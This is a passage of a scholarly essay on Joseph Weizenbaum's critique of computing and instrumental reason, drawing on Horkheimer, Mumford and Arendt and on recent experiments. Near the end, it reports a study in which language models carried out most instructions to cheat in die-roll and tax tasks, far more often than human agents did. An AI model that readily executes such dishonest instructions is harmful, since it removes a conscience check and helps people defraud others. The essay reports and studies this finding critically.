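# Joseph Weizenbaum's critique of instrumental reason

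## Who Weizenbaum was and what he took from Horkheimer, Mumford and Arendt

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, and later became one of the best-known critics of his own field. He argued that computers strengthen the much older habit of treating reason as calculation. Philosophers call this instrumental reason. People who reason this way get better at finding efficient means to their goals but stop asking whether the goals are good. Weizenbaum also feared that people who live with computers come to see themselves as machines. He made the case in an essay for the journal *Science*, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), and then at length in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

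Weizenbaum grew up in a Jewish family in Berlin and fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936. The family settled in Detroit, where he studied mathematics, interrupted his studies to serve as an army meteorologist, and later helped to build a computer at his university. In the mid-1950s he joined General Electric and worked on ERMA, a system that let Bank of America process cheques by machine. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) records that American cheque use had risen from four to eight billion a year between 1943 and 1952, and the banks were close to a crisis. Much later, Weizenbaum said it had not occurred to him at the time that such work might have social effects he would regret, according to The Guardian's *‘A certain danger lurks there’* (2023). MIT hired him in 1963 and he stayed until he retired in 1988.

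ELIZA, which he published in 1966, was a simple program. It searched each sentence a user typed on an electric typewriter for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule that took the sentence apart and returned it in altered form. When a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so the program could ask whom they meant. Its most famous version, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

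Weizenbaum had expected the illusion to fade once people learned how the trick worked. But his secretary, who knew that the program understood nothing, asked him to leave the room so she could continue her conversation with it. Some psychiatrists hailed ELIZA as a first step towards automatic therapy, and some computer scientists thought it had solved the problem of getting machines to understand language. It bothered him that people, including experts, went along so willingly. He could accept people being fooled, and in a 1962 article on a board-game program he had openly described the aim as fooling observers for as long as possible. In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), a hostile rereading of the 1976 book, the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) finds Weizenbaum's surprise a little theatrical in a man who had built the program to deceive. He also complains that Weizenbaum never backed up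 his claim that brief contact with it produced delusions in normal people, which is fair, since the evidence is a handful of anecdotes.

Weizenbaum was already worried about computers before he published ELIZA in 1966. The historian Zachary Loeb points to a 1965 symposium at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Weizenbaum called computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and predicted that computer people would one day need a doomsday clock like the atomic scientists' one. He wanted his colleagues to learn to tell right from wrong in their work and to say "I will not do this". Berry and his fellow researchers date the earliest versions of ELIZA to 1965 too, so Weizenbaum may already have watched people use it, but the public fuss over it had not yet begun.

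Weizenbaum told an interviewer that he became critical only later still, under the combined influence of the civil rights movement, the Vietnam War and MIT's weapons research. By 1969 MIT received more money from the Pentagon than any other American university, and the Pentagon had funded the project under which he wrote ELIZA. Colleagues told him that if they didn't do the work, somebody else would. According to The Guardian, he came to suspect that the excitement over ELIZA and the conduct of the war had a common root, and he looked for it well outside computer science.

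### Horkheimer on instrumental reason

Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) was a philosopher and sociologist who helped found the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists. Horkheimer (1947) began *Eclipse of Reason* by supposing that an ordinary man, asked what reason is, will eventually answer that reasonable things are useful things. Horkheimer called this subjective reason. People who reason this way choose means to ends that they more or less take for granted. If they consider the ends at all, they consider only whether those ends serve the self-preservation of a person or a community.

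He contrasted this with objective reason, which he found in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They held that the world itself has a reasonable order and that human aims have a place in it, so one can ask whether an aim is reasonable in itself. This older idea always included working out the means, but only as a small part.

According to Horkheimer, thinking began as criticism of superstition, and the same kind of criticism later led the narrow idea of reason to replace the wide one. To expose myths as human inventions, philosophers needed concepts that they took to be true of the world, so they replaced the gods with an objective order of their own. Horkheimer's example is Plato's theory of ideas, whose roots go back through Pythagorean number theory to myths about the stars. But later critics could attack the new order in the same way, and they eventually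 dismissed every claim about what is reasonable in itself as another delusion. That left reason only the procedures of classifying, inferring and calculating probabilities.

If reason only relates means to ends, it can compare two aims only as means to a third. It would then be unable to judge an aim that serves nothing further. People could want such an aim or not, but they could not be right or wrong about it. Horkheimer quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that factual judgments can be true whatever anyone thinks of them, but saw no such property in ethical judgments. Russell still condemned horrors. Horkheimer credits him with "the courage of inconsistency", because a consistent Russell would have had to admit that no actions are horrible.

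People still respect words such as "justice", "equality" and "tolerance", and constitutions still contain them. But nobody has the standing to show that they are better than their opposites, because the average modern intellectual accepts only science as an authority, and science cannot verify that justice is better in itself than injustice. That claim comes to sound as empty as the claim that red is more beautiful than blue. Horkheimer saw a political danger in this. If a powerful group finds dictatorship useful, the only objection its opponents can make that counts as rational is that the plan may backfire.

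The same thing happens on a small scale when a town council has to save money on buses. The staff find that the route with the highest cost per passenger takes a few old people to a clinic. A councillor says it would be unfair to strand them. Her colleagues know how to weigh this if she restates it as a harm they can count, such as missed appointments or lost votes. If she insists that she just means it is unfair, they treat her objection as a feeling, which they may or may not share, and go back to the spreadsheet.

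Horkheimer's philosophy is open to doubt. He did not claim that there had been a golden age, conceding that reason "has never really directed social reality", and he knew that the old concepts sound mythological today. But people who give up an objective order may still be able to argue about ends. They can point out that two aims conflict, or that a man would reject his own rule if it were applied against him. Horkheimer would presumably reply that this does not explain why anyone should care about consistency or about the people the rule is applied against. Weizenbaum did not need to settle that dispute. He needed Horkheimer's diagnosis that reason has shrunk to technique, but not a rational cosmos, because he looked for the missing standard in the values that people acquire by living a human life.

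With hindsight, one passage in *Eclipse of Reason* reads like a description of computing. Horkheimer wrote that once a word has become a tool, people can use it without thinking about its meaning, just as mathematicians carry out long operations on symbols without doing all the thinking behind them. Industry needs this shortcut to expand, he argued, but when it becomes a general habit of mind, reason becomes blind and people accept it without having understood it.

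### Mumford's myth and Arendt's problem-solvers

Lewis Mumford, an American writer on cities and technology, came to similar worries through his study of history. The Second World War and the atomic bomb had darkened his view of machines, and in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970) he attacked the belief that science and technology can solve every human problem. This belief was the myth of the title, and he later called it the basic religion of modern culture. He feared this faith in machines more than any particular machine. He also used the term "megamachine" for a large social system organised like a machine, with people as its parts. His ancient example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, and he placed the computer at the centre of the modern version. He thought people put up with the megamachine because they are bribed with a share of the goods,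 and that once they have accepted the bargain "no further choice remains".

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, another refugee from Nazi Germany, described people who had come to think this way. Her essay on the Pentagon Papers, in *Crises of the Republic* (1972), examines the Defense Department's secret history of how the United States made its decisions about Vietnam. The officials she described were intelligent and proud of being rational, but they "did not judge; they calculated", and she called their confidence that reality could be calculated "utterly irrational". Horkheimer worried that instrumental reason offers no guidance about ends. Arendt's officials were also losing track of the facts, which calculation is supposed to help with.

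### How much he owed them

Weizenbaum's debt to Mumford is the earliest and best documented of the three. In the 1972 essay he cites Mumford for the phrase "Myth of the Machine" and uses it in claiming that people have let technology formulate their questions. The essay does not mention Horkheimer or Arendt. By August of that year he was writing to Mumford, and he later sent him successive drafts of the book. Historians have only Weizenbaum's half of the correspondence, which Loeb has studied in detail. In November 1973 Weizenbaum compared his fear of writing the book to that of a layman asked to perform surgery. Mumford read the whole manuscript, and in the book Weizenbaum credits him with the idea that it can matter when a member of the scientific establishment repeats what "humanists have been shouting for ages". Weizenbaum was delighted when the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who disliked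 the book, complained that it read like Mumford.

Weizenbaum also defended Mumford in public. At a conference in 1976, the historian Melvin Kranzberg denounced the enemies of technology, Mumford above all. Weizenbaum told Mumford he had replied that optimists play a "very neat trick" by crediting every benefit to technology itself and blaming every harm on human weakness. The letters are good evidence of encouragement and shared conviction, but weaker evidence that Mumford influenced particular arguments, because without his replies nobody can tell what he got Weizenbaum to change.

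Weizenbaum quotes Arendt on the policy makers on page 14 of the book, and his subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, makes the same contrast between judging and calculating that she does. Berry concludes that she clearly influenced him, which is right about his vocabulary. But she probably gave him sharper words for an idea he already had, since in 1972 he had written, without naming her, that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand while believing they were still in charge.

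Weizenbaum borrowed more deeply from Horkheimer. He refers to him explicitly, and Sarasin traces the book's main philosophical thesis to Horkheimer's critique of instrumental reason. Their wording is also similar. Horkheimer had written that "meaning is supplanted by function or effect" and that language had become just another tool of production. In a passage Sarasin quotes from the German edition, Weizenbaum writes that computer systems have turned meaning entirely into function, and that language and reason are now only instruments for acting on things and events. But he blames the computer, whereas Horkheimer blamed a whole process of social production. Weizenbaum adds that artists' and writers' ideas have lost their force if they cannot be put into a form the computer can handle.

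Sarasin thinks that language had plainly not lost its function by the mid-1970s. Weizenbaum's sentence is indeed false if taken literally, since novels, for example, still had meaning. It is more plausible as a remark about institutions that run on such systems, where an argument that nobody can enter into the system tends to drop out of the discussion, like the councillor's remark about the bus. The back cover of the German edition quotes Weizenbaum as fighting the imperialism of instrumental reason, not reason itself.

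Herbert Marcuse and Theodor Adorno, two other members of the Frankfurt School, are often mentioned in this connection. Marcuse used the term technological rationality for thinking that makes technical efficiency the standard for social and political life. He held that this rationality was a product of history and that a different society could build different technology, which is close to Weizenbaum's insistence that machines result from decisions. Adorno, writing with Horkheimer, observed that modern thought treats whatever it cannot reduce to numbers as an illusion. Angus (1979) compared Weizenbaum's book with that observation in a review, *Wisdom and Machines*, but the comparison is the reviewer's own. When Weizenbaum lists the thinkers who had voiced "grave concern" about science and technology before him, he names Mumford, Arendt, Jacques Ellul, Theodore Roszak, Alex Comfort and Kenneth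 Boulding, but not Marcuse or Adorno. It is therefore safer to say that his ideas resemble theirs than that he drew on them.

### A programmer among the critics

Unlike these writers, Weizenbaum knew how to program and addressed other people who did. Two chapters of his book explain how computers work. He ends the book by asking for the courage to say "No!", and he ends the 1972 essay similarly: "The individual computer scientist can and must decide." He calls the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway "thoroughly immoral". It is hard to imagine Horkheimer appealing to individual conscience in this way, since he thought reason had become "completely harnessed to the social process".

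Angus, who admired the book, pointed out that Weizenbaum's approach traces the power of the computer metaphor back to human decisions but cannot explain why people make them. The Frankfurt School had at least a hypothesis, which was that people in a market society constantly equate unlike goods by a single quantity, their price, and carry the habit over into thought. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem was much harsher. In a review that Sarasin cites, he argued that the dangers lay in the global structure of power and that appeals to the conscience of scientists were a distraction.

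Lem overstates the point. Weizenbaum knew that programmers work inside institutions, and Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) argues in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* that Weizenbaum saw himself as a critic of society, not of computers. He once called the computer a mirror and said he was talking about what it reflects. Still, a critic who relies on individual refusal ought to show that enough people can refuse for it to matter, and Weizenbaum himself had doubts. In 1978 he told Mumford that the world seemed to be getting worse exponentially while his own efforts to help could grow only linearly.

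Loeb uses these letters to correct the popular picture of Weizenbaum as a lone prophet. He places him in a community of critics, several of them Jewish refugees who had seen what an efficient, organised state could do and therefore distrusted promises about technology. Ellul and Roszak also later cited Weizenbaum. The case is persuasive as far as ideas go. Sarasin would even say that it goes further than Loeb wants, because by the 1970s complaints about the machine were close to common sense in America, where Charles Reich's *The Greening of America* (1970) had been a bestseller, so making them was hardly heretical. It was different among computer scientists. Weizenbaum told Mumford in March 1976 that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and shared his concerns, but had never voiced them in public.

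## The 1972 essay: how computers change the questions people ask and how they see themselves

Weizenbaum opens the essay with a parody of the usual article on computers and society, which lists the good things computers have done, admits to some worries about privacy and unemployment, promises that better technology will resolve them, and ends by asking for more research money. He thought computers had so far affected society much less than the press supposed. Airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals served a small and mostly affluent minority, and he compared much of the industry to an island whose inhabitants live by taking in each other's laundry.

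Weizenbaum expected the important effects of computers to be indirect, and his example was the microscope. In the mid-17th century, he writes, most people thought disease was a punishment from God that upset the balance of humours in the sinner's body. Bleeding made sense as a treatment because it hurt and drained off fluid. The microscope let people see tiny organisms, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease and, by suggesting a continuous chain of life, for Darwin's theory of evolution. Both theories changed how people saw themselves and weakened the authority of the Church, which nobody who bought an early microscope had planned.

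Weizenbaum claims only that the instrument made these changes possible. The example suggests that tools can have huge side effects, but the gap of about two centuries between the first sightings of microbes and the germ theory also suggests that nobody can predict those effects by looking at the tool. Weizenbaum concedes that no one at the time could have foreseen the outcome. He thought the computer was different because academics, industrialists and journalists were already drawing conclusions about human nature from it, although it had not yet taught them much about the subject.

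Weizenbaum was bothered by how eagerly people accepted what artificial intelligence implied about them. Galileo, Darwin and Freud had each humbled humanity, and each time people had resisted, as patients in psychoanalysis resist a painful insight. An analyst would worry about a patient who accepted a humiliating suggestion and at once rebuilt his life around it, and would worry more if the analyst had merely coughed. Weizenbaum wrote that artificial intelligence had only coughed. But people also accept ideas quickly when the ideas are good, so he needed a separate reason to think that this one was badly supported.

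### Why a working model is not a theory

Weizenbaum argued that a computer model is only a description that works. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had recently published a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Weizenbaum objected that the resemblance did not help anyone understand paranoia. He wrote that a plain typewriter behaves like an autistic child, since one types a question and gets no response, but that it does not help anyone understand autism. His picture of autism is crude, but his argument does not depend on it. A model is only as good as the theory behind it, and a programmer can express a mistaken theory as precisely as a true one.

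He contrasted such programs with the work of the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle. A physicist can write down equations that anyone riding a bicycle must satisfy, whether or not the rider has heard of them. Chomsky and Halle were looking for rules of that kind for language, and wanted to know why people have these rules and not simpler ones. For example, English speakers turn "John is here" into a question by swapping two words rather than by saying the sentence backwards, and any explanation of why they do so has to involve the human mind.

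People who built language programs worked more like an engineer whose bicycle-riding machine follows a rule of thumb, such as shifting its weight to the left when it tips to the left. Weizenbaum accepted this as engineering, and he pointed out that aircraft design and aerodynamics had advanced each other in the same way. He guessed that doctors and chemists might be conversing with computers in ordinary language by the end of the 1970s, which was far too optimistic. His argument allowed for the machines' success, which he feared would tempt people to think that a machine which understands some language has "captured something of the essence of man".

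The typewriter example shows that matching one feature of human behaviour proves nothing, but it leaves open whether more extensive matching would count as evidence. If a program made the same mistakes as people across thousands of unrelated tasks, it would be odd to dismiss it as another typewriter, although someone would still have to work out which parts of the program explained the match.

### Who frames the question

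Weizenbaum thought people made this mistake because they had let technology determine which questions they asked, an idea he linked to Mumford's myth of the machine. He believed that whoever dictates the questions largely determines the answers. Sensible people saw that large data banks were a threat, for example, but they asked which electronic safeguards to add, when a simple man would have asked whether anyone needed the data banks. People had likewise replaced "is it good?" with "will it work?"

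A school buying software to watch pupils through their webcams during exams can spend months on how accurate it is and who stores the recordings. These questions are reasonable and may well improve the software. But a parent who asks whether the school should be filming children in their bedrooms at all is likely to get an answer about encryption. This is an example of instrumental reason, though Weizenbaum did not yet use the term. He is a little unfair to technical questions, since people often cannot tell whether a thing is good until they know whether it works. His complaint holds where people ask whether it works instead of asking whether it is good.

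To show that he was not exaggerating, he quoted Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon wrote that "A man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple." Simon believed that a man's behaviour looks complex over time largely because his environment is complex, and that this held even for "the whole man". He hoped that computers could help explain human behaviour because he took them to be organised somewhat like people.

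Weizenbaum replied that what Simon said about computers was true and obvious. He agreed that it hardly matters whether a computer consists of relays or transistors, and that programs are complex because their environments are complex, but he said none of this shows that people are as simple as computers. He also argued that if the behaviour of the whole man follows from simple general laws, nobody can any longer understand him as an autonomous being with "deeply internalized values", and asked, "How does one insult a machine?"

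The first half of this reply is right, but the second does not follow. Simon's argument started with an ant, in a passage that Weizenbaum (1975) later quoted too. Simon says there that his hypothesis does not depend on whether ants are simple or complex inside. His claim about where complicated behaviour comes from is compatible with having values. Suppose a vegetarian and a man on a tight budget walk through the same supermarket. Both take tangled routes, mostly because of where the shelves are, and a short rule might predict each route fairly well. But the vegetarian's rule may be what she cares about most, and sneering at it would insult her.

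A better objection would concern what Simon counts as the environment. The vegetarian can be insulted whatever the answer, but the answer matters for Simon's claim, because she brings decades of memories and loyalties into the shop. If these belong to her, much of the complexity is in her, and Simon's claim looks doubtful for the behaviour that people care about most. If they belong to the environment, the claim is safer, but the "simple" thing is only what remains of her without her history.

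Weizenbaum also refused to debate what computers could do "in principle". He thought only a technological mentality could ask whether the brain is "merely a meat machine", a phrase he took from a colleague, and he saw no need to accept the question. That comes close to rejecting a question because of where it might lead. He put the point better in Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000. There he names the colleague as Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, and discusses the word "meat". Flesh is alive, he says, while meat is something people can fry or burn. He accepts that humans process information and that machine models of them are useful, even necessary, but he objects to the words "nothing more than". His example is a hand on someone's shoulder, which means one thing to a young man who has just quarrelled with his girlfriend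 and another to a wanted criminal in a station waiting room.

Weizenbaum already said some of this in his 1972 essay, where he conceded that the computer metaphor can widen people's understanding. Marx and Freud, he wrote, still thought in terms of mechanical equilibrium, whereas programming languages let people describe processes that unfold over time and consist of smaller processes. He welcomed the metaphor as "only one of many ways to see the world" and warned that lazy minds would use it to explain everything. He also feared that only some social classes would learn to program, and that they would then lose the ability to communicate with everyone else. That fear looks odd now, since people who have never written code say that they are "hard-wired" for something or need time to "process" their feelings.

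### Experiments on how people see one another

The essay offers almost no evidence that computers change how people see themselves. Psychologists have since tested several related claims. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) comes closest to testing this one, with five main experiments run online. Kim and McGill suspected that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human, and that this lowers their view of humans towards their view of the machine.

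In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it and were then more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the other group.

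In a later experiment that came closer to a real choice, Kim and McGill had 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. The first group rated an average person 78 and the second 83, on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Everyone then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card they might win. In the first group, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% in the second. In the last experiment, with 331 people, 37% of those who had read about an emotionally sensitive virtual assistant gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50% of the others.

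These results support Weizenbaum's general worry, but they don't fit his account of how the damage would happen. He expected it to come from machines that showed intelligence, above all by understanding language. When Kim and McGill compared three medical programs in a sample of 651, a virtual therapist slightly lowered people's view of human beings, while a brilliant diagnostic program had no detectable effect. Among 451 people who watched the robot videos, the effect reversed if the description added that the robot could see infrared and X-rays. Those who watched this robot dance dehumanised people less than those who watched it do parkour. A machine that is plainly unlike us seems to do less harm to our view of each other.

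The effects are small, and Kim and McGill measured them within a single survey. Their participants watched clips or read descriptions rather than living or working with the machines. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, a 2026 experiment with 52 participants, tested longer contact. After several days of friendly conversation with a chatbot, participants rated chatbots as slightly more alive than after a period of journaling, but not clearly more humanlike. The sample is too small to settle much, but if real conversation does not make a chatbot seem more human, the process Kim and McGill describe may not start.

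Santoro and Monin's 2023 work on what they call the AI Effect points the opposite way. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in their main test read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more weight to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. So they did not come to see themselves as machines, as Weizenbaum's compliant patient would have done. But this would not have reassured Weizenbaum. When Pörksen suggested that people might take pride in what machines can't do, Weizenbaum called it a fatal flaw that "the machine becomes the measure of the human being". If people revise their idea of humanity each time a program improves, technology still shapes the questions they ask about themselves.

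In *Extended artificial intelligence aversion*, Dang and Liu (2024) found across eight studies with 2,317 participants that people saw those who sought advice from AI as somewhat less human, especially in their emotional capacity. This is again a judgement about others, whereas Weizenbaum's main fear was about how people would see themselves. Kim and McGill leave that question to future research. They think workers beside humanlike machines might accept worse conditions or might insist more strongly on their own humanity. Testing this properly would probably mean following people for years.

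### Systems without authors

Weizenbaum's other main claim was about responsibility. He began with two programs he respected: Dendral, which worked on problems in chemistry, and Mathlab, which did symbolic mathematics. He thought each contained more knowledge of its subject than many people with doctorates have. Both were based on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer disagrees with a particular piece of mathematics, and he can check it.

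Weizenbaum had in mind the programs on which governments and armies relied, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams built them over many years by patching together whatever worked, and by the time anyone used them most of the original programmers had left. He credited Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, with foreseeing this problem in 1960. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that a machine could finish its task long before anyone had worked out what it was doing, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

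Weizenbaum concluded that organisations make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and that nobody dares to change those rules because a substantial change may break the whole system. People die, so each generation has to learn its culture afresh and drops some of it along the way. He feared that a system that can only grow would pass everything on and might permanently fix what counts as a fact. He overstated this. In the late 1990s companies and governments searched through vast amounts of old code to repair two-digit dates, so people can change such systems when they are frightened enough. The work was slow and expensive, roughly as he would have predicted.

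Weizenbaum illustrated the loss of responsibility with a memory of his father, who used to end arguments by saying "it is written". As a boy, Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, guess at that person's values and disagree. Nobody can do this with a Pentagon computer system, because it has "in a very real sense no authors". The officials who use it cannot explain its output and do not feel that it is their doing. *The Limits of Computation* takes this as an early account of how hard it is to contest a computer's decision.

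But a missing author cannot be the whole problem. A tax code is also a patchwork that no single person understands, and many of its drafters are dead. Citizens can still contest a tax bill, because the rules are public and a court has to give reasons. Weizenbaum describes a patchwork for which nobody has to give reasons. When he writes that responsibility has "evaporated", he seems to mean that people stop feeling responsible and that institutions stop asking them to be. He cannot mean this literally, because he goes on to hold computer scientists responsible for what they build.

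He expected people who live under such anonymous systems to feel impotent and sometimes to fall into a "mindless rage". Recent research gives some support to a milder version of this claim. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in human resource management (HRM)* (2025) reports that employees find an organisation more dehumanising when AI is involved in personnel decisions. According to Human Resources Online's *Employees more likely to quit when AI makes promotion and pay decisions*, the research consisted of three online experiments with nearly 700 participants, and employees' reactions included a stronger wish to quit and to retaliate.

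### Does delegation loosen moral restraint?

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the people who hand decisions over. Most of its 13 experiments use a test of honesty in which participants see ten die rolls, report them, and earn one cent for each point reported. Anyone willing to lie can claim ten sixes and collect 60 cents.

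In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Among those who had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. The figure fell to about 50% when people chose example data for the machine to learn from, and to about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

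This only partly matches what Weizenbaum described. People behaved worse the less they had to spell out, but they probably had a fair idea of what would happen, whereas his officials did not understand their systems. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common expectations were correct. The vague interfaces seem to have given people deniability more than they hid the outcome from them. People did not seek this deniability, because about half chose to delegate whichever interface they had. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the experiments do not show that anyone felt less responsible.

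Two experiments help show how much of this is due to machines. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a similar experiment on tax, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to declare, on average 83% compared with 85%.

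Human and machine agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models that Köbis and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models are no longer current, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's systems. A flat prohibition that named the specific form of cheating reduced compliance most, and general reminders about fairness reduced it less. The study adds a consideration that Weizenbaum's essay left out, the conscience of the agent. Someone who delegates to a machine instead of a person may lose that check, even if his own conscience is unchanged.

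These experiments involve small sums and people who profit from their own lies. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a ministry that has used the same system for twenty years, where the official gains nothing personally and may sincerely believe the output. Weizenbaum cared most about that case, and his essay's argument about it still rests on observation.

Weizenbaum rejected the claim that big computer networks and speech recognition were inevitable. To call them that was, he wrote, "to surrender one's humanity". He asked whether governments would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations. He wanted computer scientists to be modest in public, because he thought most of the harm would come from powers that people wrongly attributed to computers. He also wanted them to be frank about errors, and mentioned a programming mistake in September 1971 that had destroyed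 117 weather balloons at once. He claimed only that the effect of computers on society was "at least in part" in computer scientists' hands. The die-roll experiments support this claim, because a system's designer has to choose between a list of rules and a dial, and that choice alone changed honesty by about 60 percentage points.

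## The 1976 book: judgment, calculation and the limits of instrumental reason

In 1972 Weizenbaum had complained that people let technology frame their questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he tried to explain how that had come about, and he now called the trouble instrumental reason. The argument is spread over the whole book. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Modern people have come to equate reason with logic (around p. 14).
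2. Whatever nobody can put into logical form then stops counting as knowledge (pp. 25–26).
3. People therefore treat conflicts between values as technical problems (around p. 14).
4. Computers turn this outlook into something that works, and reward people for holding it (p. 11 and chapter 4).
5. So moral judgment loses its standing as a way of settling what to do.

In the book's introduction, Weizenbaum blames the success of science for leading people to equate reason with logic. He compares science to a drug that people have taken in growing doses until it became a slow poison. In his view, they now see almost every real dilemma as a mere paradox that enough cold logic could untangle. His chief example is the Pentagon planners whom Arendt had described.

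To show what equating reason with logic does to knowledge, Weizenbaum quotes the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892 that the scientific man must strive for "self elimination in his judgments". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reprints Weizenbaum's comment that very few of the scientists he knew would disagree, although Pearson was in effect urging a man to become an instrument himself. Pearson's advice is sensible for reading a thermometer, but it does damage as a rule for all knowledge because it excludes whatever a person knows only from having lived. However, someone could equate reason with logic and still think that a nurse knows when a patient is frightened. Weizenbaum must therefore also show that people accept no source of knowledge except reason in this narrow sense, and he offers little evidence for this beyond the habits of his colleagues.

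He is more convincing about conflict. People had come to see confrontations between races, or between governments and the governed, as failures of communication that experts could repair with the latest information-handling techniques. Some quarrels are misunderstandings, but if one partner wants a child and the other does not, more talking will only make their disagreement clearer.

Weizenbaum goes on to say that people who deny such conflicts end up denying that human values exist at all. That goes too far, because a planner who puts lives and money on one scale usually thinks he has values and is being careful about them. He denies only that some values can't be compared. Weizenbaum would presumably reply that this still leaves no role for judgment, which is enough to support his conclusion.

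According to a passage in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a rationalistic view of society and a mechanistic image of man (p. 11). Computers also made this trend hard to reverse. Nicholas Carr's essay *Eliza's world* recalls Weizenbaum's point that the computer became indispensable only to society in the form it had helped to shape.

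### Effective procedures

"Calculation" in the subtitle means reaching a result by explicit rules that a machine could follow. Mathematicians call a set of such rules an effective procedure. It specifies every step exactly, so following it takes no insight. Long division is an effective procedure, and a child who doesn't know why it works can still get the right answer. "Cook until it looks done" is not one, because the cook has to know what done looks like.

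In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of instructions. Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is that such a machine can compute anything that an effective procedure can compute. Nobody can prove this outright, because "effective procedure" is an informal idea, but attempts to make it precise have all produced the same class of functions. An ordinary computer can do whatever a Turing machine can, if it has enough memory. So a computer can in principle perform exactly those tasks for which there is an effective procedure, and a faster computer can't perform any others.

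Some tasks provably have no procedure that can carry them out. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, so H cannot exist. This does not help Weizenbaum much. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, points out that the limit seems to apply to people too, and that computers would probably be better than people at guessing which complicated programs stop.

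Weizenbaum had a different limit in mind, which the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan summarizes in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as the claim that computers must ignore the parts of human experience that nobody can describe in a language. This does not imply that a computer cannot do what nobody can put into words. Moor describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored each position by adding up weighted features of the board and changed the weights as it played, often against itself. It started badly and eventually beat a champion. The computer followed an effective procedure throughout, but it was a procedure for learning, so nobody had to write down how a champion plays.

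### Deciding and choosing

A computer may therefore reach good results where nobody can state the rules. Weizenbaum contrasts deciding with choosing (p. 259) to show what would still be missing. According to the Social Science Research Council's page on the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computational activity that someone could ultimately program, while choice is the product of judgment. On this account, judgment can include non-mathematical factors, such as emotions.

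Suppose a housing association must decide whether to evict a man who owes four months' rent. One officer uses a points sheet. The man gets three points for ten years as a tenant and two for having a job, which makes the five that any tenant needs to stay. Another officer reads the file and finds that he stopped paying when his wife was dying. She thinks about the families on the waiting list, and about what it would be like to lose your home a month after a funeral. She decides to let him stay, though she couldn't say how many points his bereavement is worth.

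Both officers reached the same verdict, but in Weizenbaum's terms the first decided and the second chose. If the man had been a tenant for nine years and scored one point fewer on the sheet, the first officer would have evicted him and shown him the sheet as the explanation. To explain her verdict, the second officer would have to say that she thought it was right, and he could argue with her.

The points sheet has merits, because the second officer may go easy on tenants who remind her of her brother, while a neighbour in the same trouble who writes a clumsier letter may be evicted. The sheet also depends on a human choice, since people at the association decided what ten years were worth, at a meeting the tenant did not attend, and settled on three points. The first officer also makes a choice each time he follows the sheet when he could object to it. The contrast between the officers is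 therefore weak as an account of how they think, but it is a stronger point about who is responsible for the result.

Weizenbaum found people deciding in this thin sense well outside computing. On the same page he chides physicians who have become "mere conduits between their patients and the major drug manufacturers". These physicians decide only in the sense that they sign the prescriptions.

### What computers can do and what they ought to do

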